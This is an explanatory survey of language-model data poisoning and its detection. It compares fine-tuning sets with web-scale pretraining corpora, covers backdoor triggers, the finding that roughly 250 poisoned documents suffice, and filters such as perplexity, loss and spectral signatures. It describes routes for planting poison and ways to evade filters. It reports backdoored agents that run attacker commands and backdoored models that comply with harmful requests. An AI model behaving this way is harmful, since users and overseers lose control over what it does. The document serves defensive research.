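# Detecting poisoned training data in curated fine-tuning sets and in web-scale pretraining corpora

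## Poisoned training data and the two stages at which it enters

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples to change how a machine-learning model behaves. A poisoned example can be a document or a prompt paired with a response. The danger is acute for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because they learn from text that their developers did not write and mostly have not read. Poisoned examples can enter during pretraining or fine-tuning. These stages differ so greatly in the amount of data they use and in who supplies it that a detection method that works at one may be useless at the other.

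### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large corpus. It picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. It learns to do that in post-training, which is all training after pretraining. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on a much smaller set of chosen prompts with good responses. This is often followed by preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check.

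Pretraining corpora now run to tens of trillions of tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 32 trillion for the smaller of its two models and 33 trillion for the larger. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion for its model, which emphasizes Korean, code and mathematics. The best documented corpus is the smaller one used for the Olmo 3 models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI published in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens and a training mix of 5.9 trillion drawn from it. Web pages made up about 76% of that mix, and most of the rest was academic PDFs and code.

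The fine-tuning set for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 holds about 2.27 million examples. The version that answers without long reasoning was trained on 2,152,112 fine-tuning examples and 259,922 preference pairs, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). Poisoning research often uses smaller sets. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 prompt-response pairs.

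Anyone can publish text on the web, where it may be collected into a pretraining corpus. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of editing a Wikipedia article, posting on Reddit and filling one's own website with arbitrary text. Attackers can also comment on pages they don't own. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found comment systems on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most open corpora start from.

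Attackers have fewer ways into fine-tuning sets than into pretraining corpora, but these sets seem less safe than some papers suggest. Zhang and colleagues describe the proprietary ones as heavily curated and often manually verified, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats post-training data as usually safe. However, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often buy such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though it adds that this route has been studied less. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds another route, through commercial services that fine-tune a model on whatever a customer uploads. Even in a curated set, the curators may not have written most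 of the text. People chose the sources of the Olmo 3 reasoning set, which combines prompts from chats with real users, public datasets and answers from other language models, plus 290 prompts about the model's own identity.

The size of a dataset limits how much work a defender can do on each example. At a minute per example, one person could read the Alpaca set in about five months of full-time work and the Olmo 3 reasoning set in about nineteen years. The 3.87 billion documents in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix would take some 32,000 years. Size also limits automated screening, though less severely. To screen PDFs for personal data, Ettinger and colleagues ran a language model with 12 billion parameters over the first page of each of roughly 156 million documents. They used fastText, a much smaller and faster kind of classifier, for 9.7 billion web documents, and rebuilt an existing topic classifier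 in that form to save time. A defender can run several large models over every example in a fine-tuning set, or retrain without a suspicious part and compare the results.

The two stages can use similar kinds of data. Between pretraining and post-training, Olmo 3 had a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that included instructions with responses and worked reasoning, much of it machine-written. A poisoned prompt-response pair could therefore enter well before fine-tuning, in a collection of 236 million documents, too many for anyone to read.

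### From crawl to corpus

Developers filter web data before training on it, and the Olmo 3 pipeline is a fair example. It starts from a crawl, 104 snapshots from Common Crawl. Text extraction strips the page code and keeps the readable text, which gave 252.6 billion documents. Heuristic rules, which are simple tests on the address or the wording, then remove blocklisted sites, very short and very long documents, pages full of symbols or repetition, and stock spam phrases. A language filter keeps only the English documents. These steps left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication removes exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recur across documents, which left 9.7 billion. Finally, a quality classifier, a small model, scores each document by its likeness to text the developers want more of (for Olmo 3, chat and question-and-answer data). Developers drop the low-scoring documents,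 and the Olmo 3 team repeated the best ones up to seven times. As Graf and colleagues observe, these filters were not designed to detect adversarial text. They remove poison only when it also looks like spam, a copy or bad prose.

### Backdoors and triggers

Some poisoned examples change the model's behaviour for every user. Others plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Souly and colleagues studied a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger. In a pretraining corpus, a poisoned example for this backdoor is a document that changes from English to German just after the trigger. In a fine-tuning set, it is an English question, perhaps about baking bread, that ends with the trigger and is paired with a German answer. The team planted the backdoor at both stages, first by continuing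 the pretraining of an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and then by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

A trigger can be an odd string of characters, but researchers have also used long templates, topics and cues that carry over from one language to another. Li and colleagues suggest thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern in the input. Hu and colleagues used ordinary text of a kind that occurs naturally on the victim's machine. Triggers that don't rely on odd strings are harder to detect because a search for rare strings has very little to find.

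### What attackers want

The poisoning objective is the behaviour the attacker wants from the trained model. Six objectives cover most of the literature, and they differ in where a defender might see the harm.

| Poisoning objective | Needs a trigger? | Where the harm is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish on a cue | Yes | In a single example |
| Compliance with harmful requests on a cue | Yes | In a single example |
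| False claim or brand preference | No | False claim: in a single example, to a reader who knows the facts. Brand preference: only across many examples |
| Malicious command from an agent | Yes | In a single example, to a reader who checks the command |
| Diffuse sentiment or trait | Optional | Only in the trained model |
| General degradation of the model | No | Usually only in the trained model |

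Backdoors that produce gibberish or harmful compliance leave visible traces in the training data. In the poisoned documents of Zhang and colleagues, a user's message contains the trigger, and the reply is either a run of random characters or an answer to a request that the model ought to refuse. The same team tested a backdoor that makes a model repeat its private prompt, and the odd reply is visible there too. Such examples would stand out in a fine-tuning set but may pass for ordinary junk in a pretraining corpus, because the web is full of garbled pages and of people writing vile things.

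False claims and brand preferences work without a trigger and reach every user who asks about the subject. A reader can check a false claim from one document, such as Zhang and colleagues' example that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. A preference is harder to spot in a single document, because a page that recommends one make of printer over another is normal. Graf and colleagues wrote short texts in favour of particular makers of cars, aircraft and vaccines, and each reads as somebody's opinion. They look odd only when compared, because dozens of them favour the same company for different reasons.

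Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining corpus of an agent, a model that can act, for instance by running commands on a user's computer. The agent still ran an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. A security specialist reading one of the poisoned documents could probably recognise the command as dangerous, but a casual reader might not, because many of the documents resembled ordinary technical writing, which often contains legitimate commands that download and run software.

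When the poison is a sentiment spread thinly across many examples, even a specialist has nothing to find in them. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned models on terse, apparently neutral answers about topics such as unit conversion and grammar, and the models came to name the United Kingdom or Catholicism as a favourite. The effect persisted after an LLM judge, a language model instructed to flag suspicious examples, screened the data, even when the team told the judge exactly how the attack worked. The attacker needs a lot of access, however. In the main experiments every example was poisoned, and success depended on the share of poison in the set.

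General degradation means making the model less capable or less safe overall. Graf and colleagues list damaging model quality as one of two broad aims, along with influencing the model's users. Junk text is easy to spot, but a corpus already contains so much of it that a little more is not evidence of an attack. Li and colleagues found in their tests that entirely benign fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training, which suggests that an attacker could weaken it deliberately with data that no reader would object to.

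### Measuring detectors and attacks

Suppose a training set contains *P* poisoned and *C* clean examples, and a detector flags *p* of the poisoned ones and *c* of the clean ones. Three measures describe how well it did:

- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is *p* / *P*, the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is *c* / *C*, the share of clean examples that it flags.
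- Precision is *p* / (*p* + *c*), the share of flagged examples that are in fact poisoned.

If a set of 10,000 examples contains 100 poisoned ones, and a detector flags 80 of those and 99 of the clean ones, its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 1%. Its precision is only 80 / 179, or about 45%, so more than half of the flagged examples are clean. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be even lower on a set with a smaller share of poisoned examples.

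The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which a model trained on poisoned data shows the attacker's intended behaviour. For a backdoor, those prompts contain the trigger. Researchers usually also test the model on prompts without the trigger to see whether it otherwise behaves normally. Souly and colleagues call the result of this second test clean accuracy.

Success rates from different papers are seldom comparable because the papers define success differently. In their headline figures, Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if the agent issues the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. Zhang and colleagues count a reply as gibberish when its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, exceeds 100. Graf and colleagues measure how often a model prefers the attacker's brand. An unpoisoned model already scores a little over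 50% on this measure, so only the increase above that level indicates an effect of the poisoning.

A filter with high recall can still leave the attack success rate high. A filter that catches 90% of 5,000 poisoned documents leaves 500, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to plant a gibberish backdoor. The convincing test of a filter is to train a model on what it lets through and measure the attack again. Draganov and colleagues did this for fine-tuning, but very few organisations could pay to do it for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

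### Finding poisoned data, finding a poisoned model, blocking outputs

Detecting poisoned data means finding the examples themselves, preferably before training, when the remedy is simply to delete them.

Detecting a poisoned model means examining the trained model itself, by questioning it, searching for triggers or inspecting its internal workings. Routine tests help little. The largest poisoned models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned one, and after post-training they never issued the malicious command on a standard set of clean shell tasks. Audits aimed at hidden loyalties do somewhat better. Draganov and colleagues found that such audits sometimes detected an attack that every data filter had missed, though less reliably when the trait appeared only with a trigger.

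A positive audit does not identify the poisoned documents. If they entered during pretraining, the developer may have to train the model again from the start. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining, midtraining and the long-context stage together took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, while post-training took about nine days.

Some defences block bad outputs while people use the model. A filter may check each reply, or an agent may have to ask permission before it runs a downloaded program. These controls can prevent harm even if nobody learns that the model has a backdoor. They suit harms that are recognisable in a single output, such as a dangerous command. They can do little against a slanted product recommendation, because a single slanted answer looks as ordinary as a single slanted web page.

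## How detection changes with the size of the dataset

Whether a large corpus is safer than a small one depends on whether a backdoor requires a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. If it requires a fixed share, say one document in a thousand, an attacker would have to plant millions of documents in a corpus of billions, which few could do. If it requires a fixed number, a larger corpus would be no harder to poison, and the defender would have more to search. Earlier pretraining experiments mostly assumed a fixed share. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of the data. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number matters instead.

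### 250 documents at every scale

They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained versions on half and twice as much text, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

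The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger. To measure this, the team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs. An increase of 50 already indicates visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size, while with 100 documents the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The backdoor worked in the 600-million-parameter model, where they made up 0.0035% of the corpus, and also in the 13-billion-parameter model, where their share was more than twenty times smaller, at 0.00016%.

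In that comparison the model and the corpus grew together. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution. The runs with half and twice the text are evidence against this explanation, though only over a narrow, fourfold range of clean data. The model size stayed the same in those runs, and the backdoor still appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents.

The team tested a wider range of poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 5%, with their language-switching backdoor. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, regardless of the poisoning rate. The exception was when training batches contained many poisoned examples, in which case the model needed more of them for the attack to succeed. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate updates on poisoned data matters, and such a batch uses many poisoned examples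 in a single update.

Fine-tuning gave much the same result. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language switch, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes tested. The team fitted formulas to these results in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. Under the GPT-3.5 formula, an attacker needs about five more poisoned examples for a dataset of 100,000 than for one of 1,000. According to the paper, other formulas would fit the same points, so the fitted ones are a poor guide beyond the range tested.

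It is uncertain how far the result generalises. The behaviours were simple, and Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with two British institutes, notes in its summary that earlier work found it harder to plant vulnerable code or to bypass safety training. The 72 models never went through realistic post-training. In a small simulation, the team fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. This reduced the language switch to almost nothing in the open model and to below 30% in GPT-3.5, but it helps only a defender who already knows which behaviour to train away. The 5.9-trillion-token mix for Olmo 3 is about 23 times larger than the biggest corpus in the experiment, so assuming a constant number of poisoned documents at that scale is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one to plan for.

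### The same detector on two datasets

Suppose we run a detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate on two datasets, each containing 250 poisoned examples. One is a fine-tuning set of 52,000 examples, the size of Alpaca. The other is a web corpus of 260 million documents, roughly the number used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model, assuming 1,000 tokens per document.

| | Fine-tuning set | Web corpus |
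|---|---|---|
| Examples | 52,000 | 260,000,000 |
| Poisoned examples flagged | about 248 | about 248 |
| Clean examples flagged | about 52 | about 260,000 |
| Precision | 83% | 0.1% |
| Time to read the flagged examples, at a minute each | 5 hours | about 2 years |
| Poisoned examples missed | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

The detector has the same recall and false positive rate in both columns, but precision falls because the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the number of clean ones grows. With *P* poisoned and *C* clean examples, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, precision is *rP* / (*rP* + *fC*). Once *fC* is much larger than *rP*, doubling the corpus roughly halves precision. For 83% precision on the web corpus, the detector could flag no more than one in five million clean documents. If the poisoned share had stayed the same, the web corpus would contain 1.25 million poisoned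 documents and precision would still be 83%.

In the fine-tuning set, a person can read all 300 flagged examples in a day, put the 52 clean ones back and perhaps find out which contractor supplied the poisoned ones. Manual review is unlikely to be practical for the pretraining corpus, where someone would have to read 260,000 web pages, of which only about one in a thousand is poisoned.

A developer filtering a web-scale corpus, however, can delete every flagged document without reading it. This removes 0.1% of the corpus, far less than developers already discard for being badly written or in the wrong language. When Graf and colleagues ran pages with ordinary reader comments through an open filtering pipeline, only 7.2% of the pages whose comments survived text extraction passed the remaining filters. The developer could even loosen the detector until it flags 1% of clean documents, if that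 catches more poison.

This holds only if false positives are not concentrated in one kind of text. A detector tuned to Hu and colleagues' technical-sounding documents might flag mostly installation guides. Losing 260,000 of those could leave a model noticeably worse at installing software, even though losing 260,000 random documents is harmless. The problem arises sooner in a fine-tuning set, which may have only a few hundred examples on a subject. A defender who deletes flagged documents without reading them may also never learn that an attack took place.

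Because false alarms do so little harm at web scale, the defender is limited by missed poison and by the amount of computation needed. The detector has to process every document, including the 99.9% it passes. As a rule of thumb, running a language model over a token takes about a third of the computation of training the same model on it. An LLM judge as large as the model in training would therefore add about a third to the computation for pretraining, and more if it also read the pages that other filters later remove. A judge one hundredth the size would add about 0.3%.

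Screening every document with a cheap classifier and sending only the flagged ones to an expensive judge saves money, but it cannot raise recall above the classifier's own, because the judge never sees the documents that the classifier passes. The judge can only restore clean documents that the classifier flagged by mistake, and at this scale those are hardly worth keeping. Spending the money on raising the classifier's recall should help more.

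### How much recall is enough

If an attacker gets *N* poisoned documents into the raw data and the detector has recall *r*, then *N*(1 − *r*) of them survive on average. Keeping the survivors to at most *S* requires

*r* ≥ 1 − *S* / *N*.

If *S* = 100, the number of poisoned documents that failed in the pretraining experiment, the defender needs 60% recall against 250 planted documents, 96% against 2,500, 99% against 10,000, and 99.9% against 100,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, and these figures support that conclusion when the attacker can plant text in bulk. But even an imperfect filter forces the attacker to plant more documents. To get 250 past a detector with 99% recall, the attacker must plant 25,000.

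This calculation assumes that the detector's recall is fixed and that it catches or misses each poisoned document independently. These assumptions fail when an attacker can test documents against the filter beforehand. Graf and colleagues allow their attacker to run publicly released filters, and documents that all passed a filter in testing will all pass it again. Recall measured on earlier attacks then doesn't predict how many of the new documents will get through.

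100 remaining poisoned documents is not a safe number either. It is the lowest of three values that one team tested, with one kind of backdoor, and the threshold may be only slightly higher. Anthropic says that 100 documents did not "robustly" backdoor any model. In its plots of the runs with more poison, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models start to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

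Other conditions can push the threshold lower. In the fine-tuning experiments, fewer than 100 examples were enough, and raising the learning rate (the size of the step a model takes at each update) sixteenfold cut the number needed to switch GPT-3.5 into German from 90 to 20. The choice of examples matters at least as much. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied three backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model, holding the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed. The attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples were used. Most evaluations pick these examples at random, so their thresholds apply to attackers who don't choose them carefully.

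The number of poisoned documents is also an imprecise measure of an attack, because documents vary in length and can be repeated in training. The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and Anthropic points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the corpus could make that page longer. Olmo 3 allows up to seven copies of its best documents, so 36 remaining poisoned documents could appear 252 times in training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether seven copies of one document have as much effect as seven different documents, but a defender should not assume that they have less.

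A harder objective can also require more poisoned documents. The agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues fired on only 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents, a poisoning rate of 0.0005%.

### Count or percentage

Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn what the trigger means. This plausibly explains why a fixed number of examples is enough. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) works out a related effect exactly for a very small classifier, calculating how strong a trigger has to be, relative to the natural variation in the data, as the poisoned fraction shrinks. Cutting the fraction a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times stronger in a linear model, but only about three times stronger in a model that can learn its own features, as modern networks do. The fraction therefore still matters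 in this theory, but much less than a linear analysis would suggest. The paper confirms the pattern on small image datasets but not on language models.

Adding clean data can make a poisoning attack more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had written the lists under an instruction to answer in German, though they contained no German, and each prompt included the same first name as a trigger. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 similar lists from prompts without the trigger, the model gave German answers to 72% of test prompts that contained the name. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

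Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so those examples alone don't show which one the German goes with, and the model tends to associate it with the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show that the German goes with the trigger. The effect also needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, so neither the count nor the percentage is enough on its own to predict it.

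This also bears on the fine-tuning result of Souly and colleagues. For every poisoned example, their datasets contained a harmful question without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The number of these contrasting examples rose with the number of poisoned ones, and only the amount of ordinary instruction data varied independently. The experiment therefore shows that *unrelated* clean data dilutes a backdoor very little. Clarke and colleagues, however, found that unrelated instruction data weakened their backdoor without removing it entirely. Fine-tuning a test model on a suspicious batch alone can make the batch look harmless, so a defender's test has to include the clean data that will accompany the batch.

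Brand preferences have no trigger to separate them from ordinary text about the same companies, but the results of Graf and colleagues suggest that such text does not dilute them, at least before post-training. In their experiments, the amount of poison predicted the shift in preference better than the rate did. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so models of different sizes can be compared at similar amounts of poison but different rates. About 260,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.01% raised the 65-million-parameter model's preference for the attacker's brand by 9.5 points, and about 280,000 at 0.001% raised the 709-million-parameter model's by 11.1 points. Two other models matched less closely. About 600,000 tokens raised the 150-million-parameter model's preference by 16 points, while 520,000 raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's by 11.2. All of the poison came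 from 40 short texts for each pair of brands, repeated many times.

The best argument that percentage matters comes from research on how models learn facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them, even after training on each about 3,000 times. Above roughly 30%, it began to learn them quickly. The researchers explain that a model with limited capacity stores whatever most reduces its overall error, which favors common patterns in web text over rare facts.

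An attacker planting a large body of false facts would face the same competition. A single rule about a trigger takes up far less of the model's capacity, which may be why it avoids that competition. The critical percentage also falls as models grow. If it fell as fast as training sets expanded, an attack that depended on percentage would appear to need a constant number of poisoned documents from one generation of models to the next.

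Percentage is the better measure for two other objectives. One is covert sentiment, where Draganov and colleagues found that success followed the share of poison and not the number of examples. The other is general degradation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and measured how much worse the poisoned ones predicted clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poison rate *ε*:

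Δ ≈ *C* *ε*^*a*.

Both *C* and *a* changed with model size and over the course of training. The poison rates were higher than those in backdoor research because the aim was to damage the whole model.

Such a curve has no threshold, so even a mediocre filter reduces the damage. A filter with recall *r* multiplies the poison rate by about 1 − *r*, and so multiplies the damage by (1 − *r*)^*a*. If *a* were 1, a filter that caught 90% of the poison would prevent 90% of the damage. The same filter might not prevent a gibberish backdoor if the corpus held 2,500 poisoned documents, because the 250 it missed could be enough to plant the backdoor.

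## Finding outliers in a fine-tuning set

The simplest detectors for a fine-tuning set rely on poisoned examples being statistically different from clean ones. A defender scores every example and removes those with extreme scores, or sorts the examples into groups and removes a suspicious group. The defender does not need to know the trigger or the attacker's aim, but does have to choose which property of the examples to compare. Poisoned examples may differ from clean ones in their wording, in how well the model predicts their responses (the training loss), in the model's internal representation of them, or in the words that their responses share. An example can be an outlier in one of these respects and ordinary in the others.

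### Perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token of a text. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent prose has low perplexity, and inserting a nonsense string into a sentence raises it.

ONION, a method from 2021, applies this idea word by word. It deletes each word in turn and scores the sentence again with GPT-2, a small older language model. If the perplexity falls, the deleted word was out of place and may be a trigger. But clean text is full of names, slang and technical terms that also raise perplexity. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran ONION on two translation datasets with rare words as triggers. It flagged every poisoned example, but also 76.5% of the clean examples in one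 dataset and 85.4% in the other. They set the threshold at zero, so that any fall in perplexity counted, because a defender facing an unknown dataset has nothing to calibrate against.

In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used ONION to delete suspicious words from examples but kept the examples themselves. The attack success rate stayed above 90% in 10 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack, including all four in which the trigger was a biblical style of writing. A style runs through the whole sentence, so deleting a word or two does not remove it.

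A defender can also score the whole prompt. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested this on poisoned data that also improves benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to train on it. The triggers were the format of the answer options in multiple-choice questions, AI as the subject of tweets to be classified by sentiment, and certain health and safety topics in open-ended questions. The team compared equal numbers of poisoned and clean prompts.

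| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Recall at a false positive rate of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% |
| Open-ended questions | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the ranking is almost completely backwards. Here the poisoned prompts were more fluent than the clean ones. For the tweets and the open-ended questions, the team picked prompts that were already about the trigger topic and added nothing to them, so there was no odd text to find.

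### Training loss

The loss on a fine-tuning example is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens given the prompt, so it is higher when the model predicts the response badly. It is closely related to perplexity, but it is computed with the model being trained and changes as that model learns. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, proposed removing the examples with the highest loss. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) summarises their reasoning as being that a model learns the legitimate task much faster than the poison. The poisoned examples should therefore have higher loss for a while.

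How well high loss identifies poisoned examples depends on when the loss is measured. When Wu and colleagues measured it after two passes through the poisoned data, the high-loss ranking had AUROCs of 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000 on their three tasks. By then the model predicted the poisoned responses better than the clean ones, probably because the poisoned ones were easier to learn. Every poisoned tweet had the same label and every poisoned open-ended question received a refusal, while the correct responses varied.

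Al Mamun and colleagues found that loss hardly separated poisoned examples from clean ones. Their attack teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group, such as men or lawyers. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and tried dropping the half with the highest loss. This removed 4,952 clean examples but only 48 of the 100 poisoned ones, about the same as dropping half the data at random. The remaining 5,000 examples were still about 1% poisoned. The researchers conjecture that the model had already learned to refuse during its safety training, so the poisoned refusals did not produce unusually high loss.

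### Flagging low scores too

A defender could flag unusually low scores as well as high ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may help. Reversing their loss ranking would give AUROCs of 0.971, 1.000 and 1.000. Reversing the perplexity ranking would give just over 0.9 for the tweets and the open-ended questions, but only 0.586 for multiple choice.

The defender doesn't know in advance which end of the ranking holds the poisoned examples, or how many there are. Suppose that a set of 10,000 examples contains 200 poisoned ones, all among the 500 with the lowest loss. Removing those 500 also discards 300 clean examples. If the defender removes the 500 with the highest loss as a precaution, the two cuts together discard about 8% of the clean data, and only one in five of the removed examples is poisoned. Filtering on more scores removes more clean data, and cutting 5% from each end of three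 independent scores would remove about 27% of it.

Deleting the flagged examples would remove some kinds of clean data more than others. Examples with very low loss include short factual answers, standard formats and legitimate refusals, and deleting the refusals could weaken the model's safety training. Examples with very high loss include hard problems and rare subjects, which may be why the developer wanted the data. A person could review the 1,000 flagged examples instead, but that helps only if they can recognise the poison by reading it.

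Removing both the highest-loss and the lowest-loss examples probably wouldn't stop the refusal attack either. If 48 of its 100 poisoned examples were in the high-loss half, the other 52 were in the low-loss half, so looking for them among the lowest-loss examples would work about as well as picking at random.

### Clusters and directions inside the model

A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, at every layer. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both assume that a backdoored model uses different internal computations to produce the attacker's response than to produce normal responses. The defender must first fine-tune a model on the suspicious data, which is practical for a small set, and then record the model's representation of each training example.

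In activation clustering, the defender takes each example's representation from the last hidden layer and compresses it to a few dimensions, because distances between very long lists of numbers are noisy. A clustering algorithm such as k-means then splits the examples into two groups, placing each example with the nearest group average. The defender treats one group, typically the smaller, as poisoned, but k-means returns two groups even when the data contains no poison.

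Spectral signatures, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, look for a single direction that separates the poison. The defender subtracts the average representation from each one, stacks the results into a matrix and computes its top singular vector, *v*, which is the direction in which the data varies most. The score of example *i* is the squared projection on that direction:

*s*ᵢ = ((*r*ᵢ − *m*) · *v*)²

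where *r*ᵢ is the representation of the example and *m* is the average. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores.

Take four clean examples and one poisoned one, with representations of only two numbers. Their average is (1, 0).

| Example | Representation | After subtracting the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 and 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Clean 3 and 4 | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
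| Poisoned | (5, 0) | (4, 0) | 16 |

After the subtraction, the squares in the first coordinate add up to 20 and those in the second to 4, so the data varies most along the first coordinate and *v* is (1, 0). Each example's score is then the square of its first coordinate, and the poisoned example stands out clearly.

Now suppose the clean examples are more varied, at (0, 3) and (0, −3). The squares in the second coordinate add up to 36, so *v* becomes (0, 1). Each clean example scores 9 and the poisoned one scores 0, although its representation has not changed. Adding the squared projection on the second singular vector would fix this case by raising the clean scores to 10 and the poisoned score to 16. Researchers working on code have extended the method to several singular vectors for similar reasons. However, real representations have thousands of dimensions, and each extra vector also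 brings in more of the natural variation.

An isolation forest measures how easily each example can be separated from the rest. Each of its many random trees picks one coordinate, cuts the data at a random value between the smallest and the largest, and repeats this within each part until every example is alone. With the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the first cut isolates the 20 with probability 16/19, or 84%, whereas isolating the 2 always takes at least two cuts. The examples that need the fewest cuts on average across the trees are the most suspicious. This works well for scattered outliers. Fifty nearly identical poisoned examples are harder to find because it takes many cuts to separate them from one another, but building each tree from a small random sample of the data reduces the problem.

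*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested activation clustering and spectral signatures on poison without a trigger. Each poisoned example paired an ordinary description of a programming task with code that worked but was insecure. The study used three small code models and training sets of about 1,200 examples, up to 20% of them poisoned. Spectral signatures flagged roughly a tenth of the data at every poison rate, even when none of it was poisoned. In the best case, at 20% poison, the method caught a quarter of the poisoned examples, and half of what it flagged was poisoned. On the weakest model it caught only 2% of the poisoned examples, while flagging a tenth of the data at random would catch about 10%.

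Activation clustering was less stable. Its best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.40. On clean data, one combination of compression and clustering algorithms flagged 61% of examples and another flagged 1%. A defender with no labelled poison would have little basis for choosing between them. Larger models may form better representations, but activation clustering, spectral signatures and isolation forests all failed to stop the covert-sentiment attack of Draganov and colleagues, in which the poison had no clean majority to stand out from.

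Clusters form when the attack is cruder. Zhao and colleagues poisoned four question-answering datasets so that a trigger made the model add the same invitation to click a link. CUBE, a method that clusters hidden representations, caught between 98% and 100% of the poisoned examples. Its precision was only about 19% to 55%, so a defender who removed every flagged example would also discard many clean ones. CUBE and a method that clusters gradients both did badly once more than half of the data was poisoned.

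GradSentry scores each example by its gradient instead of clustering the examples. The gradient is the change that training on that example would make to the model's output layer, and the score measures how evenly this change spreads over independent directions, from 0 to 1. Poisoned examples scored higher, and the method caught all of them in all 16 settings, with precision from about 54% to nearly 100%. According to the GradSentry paper, their gradients are more spread out because a poisoned example has to teach both the normal task and the link between trigger and response.

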